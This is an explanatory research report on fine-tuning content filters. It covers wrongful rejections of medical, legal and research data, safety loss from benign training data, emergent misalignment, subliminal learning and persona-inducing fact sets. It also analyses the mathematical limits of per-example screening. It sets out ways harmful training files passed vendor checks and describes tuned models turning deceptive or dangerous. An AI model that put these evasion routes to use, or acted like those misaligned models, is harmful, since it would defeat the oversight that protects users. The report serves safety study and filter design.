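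Files of hate speech sometimes pass moderation. In *Improving Hate Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API on samples of 100 and 250 online comments. They tuned a separate model at each sample size for labels from each of five groups of people, making ten models. The samples kept the proportions of the full dataset, and 238 of the 494 comments in the test results were hateful or toxic. If the training samples were similar, OpenAI accepted ten files in which nearly half the comments were abusive.

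A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* had called it "effectively impossible" to fine-tune the same model on moderation examples. Umansky and colleagues' files may have passed because the model learned to reply with only a short label, or because the instructions were in German and the filter is weaker in that language. The published material doesn't show which explanation is right.

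### Why the mistakes cluster

Campbell and colleagues measured how much chat models' mistaken refusals cluster on similar prompts. For each prompt, they found the ten others closest in meaning. The models had refused 32.7% of these neighbours when they had refused the original prompt, and 12.3% when they had answered it. A file about malware analysis consists almost entirely of similar examples, so a classifier's false positive rate on it may be many times the published average and well above a file-level limit.

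Long documents are more likely to be flagged because any passage can trigger a flag. In *MedAlign* (2023), a test of language models on patients' health records, the filter on Azure's live GPT-4 service blocked 44 of the 303 questions (14.5%). The researchers thought descriptions of anatomy were probably the cause, and gave the example of a note about an infant who had trouble breastfeeding and pushed out the nipple with her tongue.

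*Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* reports a much lower rate from the same service, which blocked 3 of 200 emergency department notes. Each of these was a single note, while MedAlign's questions covered whole records, which probably explains part of the difference. Both figures are proxies for how often the fine-tuning filter rejects data, although Microsoft says it based its fine-tuning checks on the live system.

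The same accumulation occurs with text unrelated to medicine. For *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers sent language models requests containing up to 1,024 summaries of Wikipedia articles. Two Chinese services, Z.ai and Moonshot, blocked the largest requests as unsafe or high-risk but accepted smaller ones. The error messages did not identify which summary was responsible. These services' filters may target different subjects from American ones, but a large training file can be blocked in the same way if the vendor rejects the whole file over a single flag.

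### Rejections that customers have reported

The public cases at OpenAI and Azure are these:

| Date | Service | Data | What the customer reported | Thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Scientific papers for use in healthcare | The filter flagged lines that the public Moderation API passed | *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization* |
| Undated | OpenAI, GPT-3.5 | Hateful messages with replies opposing them | OpenAI rejected the file for hate | *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content* |
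| July 2024 or later | OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | Political statements for an academic classifier | OpenAI rejected the file, although the same task had run on GPT-3.5 | *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* |
| 14 October 2024 | Azure, GPT-4o | Conversations, including film and television dialogue | The job failed for violence, even after cleaning | *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* |
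| 25 February 2025 | Azure | Examples for a classifier | The job failed with 70 flags for violence, despite approval to change filters on deployed models | Ayala |
| Undated | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models | Data the customer called clean | OpenAI rejected a file that it accepted for GPT-3.5 | *Fine-tuning blocked* |
| Undated | OpenAI | Data from earlier successful jobs | Of two simultaneous jobs on the same data, one finished and one failed | *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* |

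These threads don't show how often legitimate data is rejected, because the people who post are mostly customers with a problem. Some of their data may also have had problems they hadn't noticed, like the industrial photographs that turned out to include faces. Almost none of the files are public. The best exception is the academic's second rejected file, a well-known collection of tweets from 2018, which other researchers could have uploaded to test the filter.

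Several complaints concern text that fits no obvious harm category. The healthcare customer's flagged lines included people's names and Google search results. Another customer in that thread blamed the mention of a celebrity. In the political thread, two customers said ChatGPT had written most or all of their training data, and a third had a file blocked even though no example in it scored above 0.12 on the public Moderation API. Either the live filter screens for things the public classifier doesn't, or it makes many mistakes, and customers can't tell which from the error message.

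Another complaint is that data accepted once is later rejected. The customer with two simultaneous jobs said that all the data had been through fine-tuning before without trouble. OpenAI may have changed its filter since then, or the filter may vary from run to run, as some live filters do. Moonshot's live filter let a request through twice, then blocked the same request ten times in a row. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on answering questions from health records, a content filter affected 11 cases, most of which went through on a retry. The model itself refused another 8 cases, all with sensitive clinical content, and those refusals persisted.

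### Measured false positives by field

The best evidence on these rejections comes from medicine. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Li, Sun and colleagues tested four classifiers on 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 ordinary questions from American medical licensing exams.

| Classifier | Harmful queries blocked | Exam questions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 of 1,100 | 7.4% |
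| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 1,063 of 1,100 | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 1,044 of 1,100 | 5.3% |
| omni-moderation (OpenAI's Moderation API) | 506 of 1,100 | 0.2% |

With a limit of 1% flagged lines per file, any of the three guard models would reject nearly every large file of these exam questions. Omni-moderation would accept nearly all of the files but miss more than half of the harmful queries. If OpenAI's live filter flagged medical text as rarely as its public classifier does, the healthcare customer's papers would probably have passed.

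The researchers' examples of questions that Llama Guard wrongly blocked include one about easing breathing distress in dying patients and one about how intensive-care staff can prevent sedatives from suppressing a patient's breathing. Exam questions are tidier than clinical notes, so a filter could wrongly block hospital records more often.

In Waibl and colleagues' benchmark, the same small ShieldGemma model caught only 18% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Here it caught about 95% and wrongly blocked 5.3%. The two tests used different texts, but a difference this large probably also reflects a different threshold or prompt. A vendor's choice of settings could therefore matter as much to a medical customer as its choice of classifier.

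In law, the rates are much higher. On the Cal Bar part of *Poly-Guard*, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 63% of acceptable examples on average, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails flagged 11%. On the Florida Bar part, Amazon's filter wrongly flagged 5.5%. ShieldGemma 2B and the first Llama Guard flagged none of the acceptable Cal Bar examples, possibly because they flag very little legal text of any kind. The acceptable examples are probably written to resemble violations, so a law firm's ordinary files should be wrongly flagged less often.

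General data can be flagged too. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that omni-moderation flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public set of instructions and replies from Nvidia. One flagged example contains a passage that begins "Death is a funny thing" and asks what death is. Some of the other flags may be correct. The same classifier flagged only 0.2% of the medical exam questions, so a customer can't predict the result from how sensitive a field sounds.

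Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on mental health records, vulnerability reports or malware analysis. The only evidence for mental health is the case of the research student whose 800 examples failed OpenAI's check in about 2023, and the only evidence for security is the chat refusals.

Published accounts of blocked tuning jobs on ordinary data are also rare. The clearest is by Bowen and colleagues, who ran jobs on text from books alone. OpenAI's post-training check blocked GPT-4o mini in both experiments that included such a job, and GPT-4o in one of them. The data filter had accepted the files, although one excerpt from the books describes a man firing a 100-round drum of bullets, so it seems to tolerate some violent fiction. The Azure customer with the film dialogue may have faced a stricter filter or had more violent scenes.

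### What a rejected customer can do

A customer can ask the vendor to review the decision, but the forum accounts are discouraging. The academic asked OpenAI to exempt the political dataset and had heard nothing almost three weeks later. Another customer wrote to OpenAI's researcher access and safety teams and was still waiting after a month. The poster who wrote as OpenAI staff did look up one customer's image file and list the lines to check, so a review is possible. However, no formal appeal process for text files appears in these threads. At Microsoft, approval to change the content filters doesn't apply to the fixed thresholds of the fine-tuning checks.

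Vendors advise customers to remove flagged lines. This works best when the lines were included by accident, such as an abusive message in a set of customer emails. One customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* had to cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it for GPT-4o mini. The customer dropped every example with a message that scored above 0.001 in any category, then removed some lines about politics by hand. The 15 lines left were above OpenAI's minimum of 10 but far below the 50 it recommends starting with.

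Even a less drastic cut can ruin a project. The academic refused to drop examples because the tuned model would no longer have been comparable with the earlier ones. For a classifier like Ayala's, the flagged lines show the model what to detect. If the customer removes only the worst of them, the model never trains on severe cases, which are usually the ones the tool most needs to catch. The customer might not notice, since a test set cleaned the same way would contain no severe cases either.

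Some customers split their files and submitted the parts to find the offending lines. This is slow, and small parts often passed when the whole file didn't, which is consistent with a limit on the number of flags. The researchers with the encyclopedia summaries needed 105 requests to find the ones that triggered Moonshot's filter. This was practical because Moonshot doesn't charge for rejected requests, and a request takes far less time than a tuning job.

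Another vendor may accept the data, since classifiers disagree widely. Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication gave seven moderation systems the same artificial sentences about different groups of people. Mistral's classifier was the most likely to call them hate speech, and GPT-4o and Perspective API were the most restrained. The systems disagreed most about groups defined by education, interest or class. These are public classifiers, though, and the results don't show which vendor's fine-tuning filter is the most lenient.

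Moving to another provider can also be expensive. In the 2023 healthcare thread, a customer considering leaving OpenAI ruled out Azure because it charged $7 an hour, or about $5,000 a month, to host a tuned model whether or not anyone used it. OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers will soon have to move anyway, because the service is closing.

The counterspeech customer got a different suggestion, to download an open model and tune it on their own computer or a rented one, where no vendor screens the file. The customer then does the technical work, takes full responsibility for what the model says, and gives up the proprietary model they wanted. This may be the better choice anyway for a hospital that can't send patient records outside its own systems.

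Customers can also skip fine-tuning and put their instructions and examples in the prompt, though a prompt can hold far fewer examples than a training file. The live model's filter still applies, but Azure customers can adjust it. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the default filter blocked clinical prompts whose language it classified as violent, so the hospital team replaced it with a custom configuration. Prompting is probably the easiest solution for an organisation in Ayala's position, which already had permission to change its filters.

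### What a missed file costs

The vendor has reasons to accept some wrongful rejections. Qi and colleagues showed that a handful of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training. In a policy brief on their experiment, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) argues that tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. A company that keeps its weights private partly for safety loses much of that benefit if customers can remove the safeguards through its own service.

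The two errors also harm different people. When a vendor rejects a good file, one customer loses time and perhaps a product, but can complain or go elsewhere. When it accepts a bad one, the tuned model can give harmful answers to anyone its owner chooses, and the people harmed may never learn why. The vendor can still catch the problem in the post-training check, but that check also makes errors, such as blocking Bowen and colleagues' book text.

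A vendor also cannot rely on what customers say about their purpose. Campbell and colleagues suggest that chatbots may treat claims of authorisation as suspicious because attackers often make the same claims. A tuning service has the same difficulty judging a customer's stated purpose for each upload. The replies in a file sometimes reveal the purpose, but a file of detailed answers about drug overdoses could come from a poison centre or from someone who wants to hurt people. To tell them apart, the vendor would need to verify who the customer is, which takes staff time that a self-service product is meant to save.

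Bowen and colleagues guess that OpenAI doesn't set a stricter threshold on training data because that would produce too many false positives. If they are right, OpenAI already accepts some harmful data to avoid rejecting legitimate customers' data, and the files in the forum threads were rejected even under this more lenient threshold.

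## Can a file of harmless-looking examples still produce an unsafe model?

A file of harmless-looking examples can produce an unsafe model, even by accident. Training on ordinary questions and answers can weaken a model's refusals. Training on examples with one narrow fault, such as insecure code, can change how the model behaves on subjects that aren't in the file. A per-example filter may flag nothing in either kind of file. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and recent tests on OpenAI's models show much less accidental damage than tests did in 2023.

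### Safety loss from ordinary data

In 2023, OpenAI accepted openly harmful training files from Qi and colleagues. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers, to imitate a customer with no bad intentions. They tested the model for harmful answers before and after a single training pass, using the same test as in their other experiment. They did the same with Llama 2 7B, and also trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images.

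| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's starting figures differ across datasets because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after tuning.

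This is far less damage than the 88.8% that followed training on ten openly harmful examples, but these customers would have had no reason to expect any damage. OpenAI's service accepted both datasets for training, and neither contained anything that would have justified blocking it with a content filter. A filter strict enough to reject Alpaca would probably reject most customers' data.

Both models also lost more of their refusals on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other subjects, whichever dataset the researchers used. One explanation they offer is that the original safety training covered these subjects less well.

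They also tried mixing harmful requests paired with refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250 of these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before tuning.

A customer who adds 1,000 refusals to a training file to protect the model could have the file rejected as harmful, because a per-example filter may flag the requests being refused or even the refusals.

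### Does it still happen in newer models?

Harmless-looking examples can make open models less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 examples from versions of either Alpaca or Dolly that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds (the starting points for the random choices made in training) and tested the tuned models on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the tuned model fulfilled substantially more of them than the original did.

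The results also varied between repeats. After four passes over Dolly, one copy of the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%, although only the seed differed. Many studies train each model only once because of the cost, so a difference of that size in their results could be due to chance.

By contrast, when Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the tuned versions fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original on average, though the results varied a lot. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during training or when the model is in use. The few harmful answers that remained could be worse than before, and one was a death threat, unlike anything the original model had produced.

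The other recent result for an OpenAI model is also mild. In one audit from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 7.33% of test requests after training on Alpaca, compared with 5.33% before. The benchmark has 330 requests, so the increase is only six or seven answers and could easily be chance.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that tuning three speech-processing models on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get around their safety training from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers chose recordings that were close to harmful ones, so this is nearer to a worst case than to what a typical customer would see. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites similar findings for text, where the choice of harmless examples also affects how much safety a model loses.

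Training on harmless examples can also weaken trained habits other than refusal. According to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), just 125 training steps on harmless instructions made Gemma and Llama models more likely to follow cues in a prompt, whether or not they had been trained to resist such cues.

The accidental loss of safety that Qi and colleagues found is still a problem for open models, but the published effect on OpenAI's newer models is small or absent. Customers who tune open models on a hosting service are therefore probably at greater risk, unless the host adds its own protections.

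### Why harmless data has this effect

Researchers have several explanations for why harmless-looking examples can make a model unsafe, and they may all be partly right. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises the main ones. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of a reply, or depend on a small part of the model's weights, so that modest changes in the wrong place undo it. A model may also drift back towards the behaviour it learned from web text, because that original training used vastly more data than the safety training. Other explanations concern the customer's data, such as how closely it resembles the safety training data.

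Fraser and colleagues tested whether the process of tuning itself makes a model less safe. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on its own answers instead of the datasets' answers. The resulting models were much less harmful than the ones trained on the original answers. After one pass on its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer than before, although it ended up slightly less safe after more passes. The researchers conclude that the loss of safety comes mainly from content that is new to the model.

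If they are right, the risk depends on how the file differs from what the model already does. A filter that checks only the file can't measure that difference, however accurately it classifies the text.

### Emergent misalignment

In the cases so far, tuning removed some of the model's existing restraint. It can also teach the model something broader than the examples contain. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which Betley and other researchers published early in 2025. They tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the problem. In conversations unrelated to code, the tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

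*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeats the experiment on GPT-4o and finds worse behaviour on all six tests. Bad behaviour increased by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

Insecure code is not the only training data that can make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models fine-tuned on correct answers behaved normally, while those fine-tuned on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When a user asked a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three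 suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which excluded absurd replies, because models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Even so, the subtle errors, which are harder to spot in a file, were at least as harmful.

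In reinforcement fine-tuning, the harm can come from the grader instead of the examples. Wang and colleagues also used this method on o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers to ordinary questions, and again the model became misaligned. A filter that reads only the uploaded prompts would find nothing wrong.

### What the model infers from the file

The leading explanation is that the model learns which kind of character would write such answers. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour.

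Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team then searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. On this account, a file of insecure code, though it contains no villains, leads the model to act like villains it learned about earlier in its training.

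The same file can affect two models differently. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes taking many checkpoints saved during a model's pre-training and fine-tuning each on the insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites work that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. A vendor could accept a file that causes no trouble in one model, then get a badly behaved model by training the next version on the same file.

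### Did a filter catch these files?

OpenAI's service accepted the insecure code. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* describes using that file to tune GPT-4o, and running it and seven other harmful training files through OpenAI's Moderation API. The API flagged no examples in most of the eight files. The two files with the most flags included text from HelpSteer, the legitimate Nvidia dataset, and in at least one of them every flag was on the HelpSteer text.

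OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on HelpSteer itself, though the public classifier flags 10.75% of it. A file-level limit of 1% on those flags would have rejected the dataset. Either OpenAI allows far more flags than that, or its own filter flags much less of this dataset. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with customers having their files rejected even after removing every flagged example.

The Moderation API missed the insecure code and the bad advice about brakes because none of its 13 categories covers them. A code scanner might find the security holes, and an LLM judge with enough expertise might recognise many of the wrong answers, so the poor result on insecure code doesn't show that judging one example at a time can't work.

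A filter for insecure code would create new false positives, though. Betley's team also tested a version of their dataset in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and it didn't cause the broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The filter would still flag that code, so a security instructor would have the same trouble as the medical customers whose exam questions look like poisoning advice.

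### When ordinary data hides the problem

Real training files often mix some bad examples with many good ones, and the good ones do help. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code. They also found that wrong answers written by people, unlike those written by a model, caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

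Dubiński and colleagues found that the suppression can be superficial. They tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation, then asked the usual test questions. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When they asked the same questions with instructions that resembled the coding data, the misbehaviour came back:

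| Insecure code in the file | GPT-4o, coding-style instructions | GPT-4.1, coding-style instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues built files in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes, all for fish dishes, contained a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o trained on the 20% version gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But when the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

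The researchers trained these models through OpenAI's API and could use them afterwards. So neither the data filter nor the post-training check stopped files in which as many as three recipes in ten were poisonous, although a careful reader could have spotted the poison in any one of those recipes. The result is also a reason to rely less on the post-training check as a backstop. A model that misbehaves only on subjects close to its training data can pass a check made up of general questions, and customers will ask about those subjects most.

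### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, an expert reading one example could still find the fault. Cloud and colleagues reported a case in 2025 where there seems to be nothing to find. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) sets out the procedure, which has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model an instruction such as "You love cats". This model is the teacher.
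2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continue a sequence of numbers, and discard any output that refers to the trait.
3. They fine-tune the original model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The result is the student.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often its answers express the trait.

The student often picks up the teacher's preference, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of these sequences and reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's API, and also in an open Qwen model.

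In this experiment, the researchers removed every visible reference to the trait before training, but the student model still acquired it. The trait was a harmless preference for cats. The audit researchers used the same method with a misaligned teacher model. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted the resulting file of numbers, and the GPT-4.1 model trained on it gave harmful answers in their tests. The audit researchers consider this an unlikely way to misuse a fine-tuning service because it may require a misaligned teacher with the same architecture as the student.

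Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues attributed it to teacher and student starting from the same weights, in which case training the student to copy any of the teacher's outputs also moves its other behaviour towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, as its title indicates, attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts both accounts. In its experiments, the trait passed between models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures, and without LoRA. But those models had not yet been trained to act as assistants, so the results may not apply to the models that customers fine-tune.

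The effect is also fragile. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites evidence that the trait can disappear when the system prompt in use differs from the one in training. It adds that existing ways to prevent the transfer require knowing which trait to look for, and a vendor doesn't know that when it receives a stranger's file of numbers.

A customer could also produce an unsafe model by accident. Some customers, including two in OpenAI's forum thread on political data, train on text that another model wrote. If that model has a hidden fault, the tuned model might inherit it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with real customers' files.

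### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

Late in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a set of facts can change its whole persona even if each fact is harmless. A single example might give a favourite composer or a place of birth that fits thousands of people. Together, the facts fit only one person, and the model starts to answer as that person. One of these datasets produces a Hitler persona, and Dubiński and colleagues reused it in their own tests.

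We found no published test of a filter on these datasets. A per-example filter would probably catch little, because a statement about someone's taste in music belongs to no harm category. A filter that flagged every fact that is true of Hitler would also flag many other people's biographies.

Other researchers have since used similar sets of facts for a wider range of figures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) covers 15 historical personas and compares how far different texts pushed a model towards positions that were common in the past. Facts about the right person scored 0.88, a random mixture of facts about the other 14 people scored 0.67, and Wikipedia text scored 0.33. Much of the shift therefore came from reading biographical facts of this kind, and matching them to one person added less. The study measures what a model treats as true while playing a role,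 so its scores don't show how dangerous the model becomes.

According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), how often a tuned model shows a persona within the subject of its training data often predicts how often it shows the persona on other subjects, though the relationship has to be fitted separately for each pair of subjects. A vendor could use it to estimate how far a known persona will spread, but only after training the model and noticing the persona. In the same study, LoRA and weight decay (which keeps a model's weights small) generally reduced the spread only by making the model learn less of what the file was meant to teach.

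### A mathematical limit on judging single examples

There is a simple limit on how well any per-example filter can do. Suppose the examples in harmful files come from a probability distribution P and those in legitimate files from Q, so that P(x) is the chance that an example from a harmful file is x. The filter flags a set A of examples. Let D be the share of examples it flags in harmful files, and let F, the false positive rate, be the share it flags in legitimate files.

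The total variation distance between P and Q measures how different they are. It is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over every example x that is more common in harmful files than in legitimate ones. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common. The limit is that D − F can't exceed this distance, and the proof takes two lines:

D − F = the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over all x in A

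≤ the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over all x where P(x) > Q(x) = the total variation distance

The second line can't be smaller than the first because it leaves out every negative term and includes every positive one. The proof makes no assumption about how the filter works, so the limit applies to a perfect LLM judge as well as a keyword list.

If the distance is 0.03 and the false positive rate is 1%, the filter can flag at most 4% of the examples in harmful files. Even so, the filter can be useful when combined with the file-level rule. In a file of 5,000 examples, it would flag about 50 if the file is legitimate and, at best, about 200 if it is harmful. If the examples are independent, these counts typically vary by only about 7 and 14 flags, so a limit of 100 flags would separate the two kinds of file almost perfectly.

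The rule is less reliable for small files because they produce few flags. A legitimate file of 100 examples averages 1 flag, and a harmful one averages 4. Rejecting every file with at least 3 flags would catch about 77% of the harmful files but also block about 8% of the legitimate ones.

The calculation also assumes that all legitimate files resemble each other, but they vary widely. At the rate OpenAI's public classifier flags HelpSteer, a file of 5,000 HelpSteer examples would get about 540 flags, more than twice as many as the harmful file in this calculation. A limit high enough to accept the HelpSteer file would also accept the harmful one.

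Harm can be obvious even when the distance is small. If 3% of a file is openly harmful and the rest is ordinary, the distance is at most 0.03, yet a perfect classifier would flag exactly the harmful 3%. The limit becomes a serious obstacle when the difference is spread thinly over many examples, or when individual examples don't differ at all.

If P equals Q, the distance is 0, and any per-example filter flags harmful and legitimate files at the same rate, even though the files can still differ. Suppose each example records one coin flip, and the flips are random in an ordinary file but strictly alternate between heads and tails in another. A single flip is equally likely to be heads in either file, so neither scoring flips one at a time nor limiting the number of heads can distinguish the files, but anyone who reads several lines in order can see the pattern.

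Real files rarely match this ideal case. A subliminal file must differ statistically from a file of ordinary numbers, because identical files would produce the same behaviour in the student model. But a filter must be designed to detect the difference, and it may perform far below the mathematical limit. With the biographical facts, most of the danger lies in how the examples fit together, which a check of the whole file could detect but a per-example filter could not. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that defences which look for individual harmful samples are fundamentally limited in how well they can prevent misuse.

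### Is the filter still worth having?

The filter is still useful. A file of ten openly harmful examples is the cheapest and most damaging case on record, and it takes no skill to make, but classifiers also detect this kind of file best. The subtler files in these studies needed thousands of examples, a misaligned teacher model or an unusual dataset. Qi and colleagues say only that moderation alone "may be insufficient". The filter also helps to keep illegal and abusive material off the vendor's systems.

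However, making the filter stricter is a poor way to deal with harmless-looking files. Lowering the threshold on a violence category doesn't help catch insecure code or number sequences, and it wrongly rejects more forensic reports and crime novels.

Passing moderation can also give customers false reassurance. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who tunes a model as a chatbot for high school students and trusts its original safety training. If the file passes moderation, the customer may take that as a sign that the finished model is safe, even though the filter checked only the text of the examples. Customers can test the tuned model by sending it harmful requests and comparing its answers with the original model's. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that some of these requests should match the style and subjects of the training data.

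## How could the filter be improved without rejecting more legitimate customers?

Moving the filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a vendor has to change what the filter checks or what happens after it flags an example. No vendor has published a test of such changes on customers' files, so most of the evidence comes from chat moderation and small experiments.

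### Two-stage screening

In two-stage screening, a classifier that uses little compute scores every example, and an LLM judge checks only the flagged examples. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of harmful examples and 2% of acceptable ones, and the judge confirms 95% of the harmful examples it receives and 10% of the acceptable ones. If their errors are independent, the combined detection rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the false positive rate is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%.

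The vendor loses five percentage points of detection but removes 90% of the false positives. A file of 5,000 acceptable examples would average 10 confirmed flags instead of 100, so it would easily pass a 1% limit on flagged examples. It would still fail under a rule that rejects a file for any flag, which Microsoft seems to use.

Having a judge review flagged examples could help medical customers a lot. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 7.4% of the medical exam questions in Li and colleagues' test. At that rate, a file of 5,000 such questions would get 370 flags. If the judge threw out nine in ten of them, 37 would remain and the file would usually pass.

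But the errors are probably not independent. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. Suppose the judge repeats the classifier's flag on half the examples and decides independently on the rest. It would then confirm 55% of the wrongly flagged examples, and the combined false positive rate would be 1.1% instead of 0.2%. The medical file would keep about 200 flags and fail.

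Using models from different companies would help, but some texts are hard for any model. The acceptable examples that reach the judge are the ones that look most harmful, such as a note on a fatal overdose. The judge will therefore wrongly flag a larger share of them than its published false positive rate on ordinary text suggests.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small, fast decision models, reports that combining such a model with an LLM judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds, because the two made the same mistakes. The tests were on the quality of chatbot answers, so the gain could differ for moderation.

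The judge also can't catch harmful examples it never receives. OpenAI's public classifier flagged only 38% of scam prompts in Waibl and colleagues' test, and a judge that reviewed only the flagged prompts could not raise that figure. A vendor can lower the classifier's threshold, since flagged examples now get a second check instead of being rejected outright. It can also send the judge every example that scores near the threshold, including those just below it. For a threshold of 0.15, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) recommends sending on texts that score from 0.10 to 0.20, because a band from 0 to 0.30 would send on so many that the judge would account for most of the running time.

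Another option is to give the small classifier the easier task of detecting an example's subject, and leave the policy decision to a second model. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm in its live products, where small classifiers pick out content on the subject and an internal model called Safety Reasoner decides how it fits OpenAI's policies. If a vendor did this with training data, a toxicologist's whole file might go to the second model, but it would not be rejected for its subject alone.

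### What the second stage costs

The best-documented system of this kind protects Anthropic's live chats against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a cheap classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to an expensive one. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much to run, so the pair costs about 43% of what the expensive classifier would cost on all traffic. Total costs fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the earlier system, but a factor of three came from using a newer expensive classifier.

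The final version flagged 0.05% of live traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. That rate is excellent for chat, and it covers only one group of harms. But a file of 5,000 examples would average 2.5 flags at that rate, and rejecting every file with a flag would turn away about 92% of such files.

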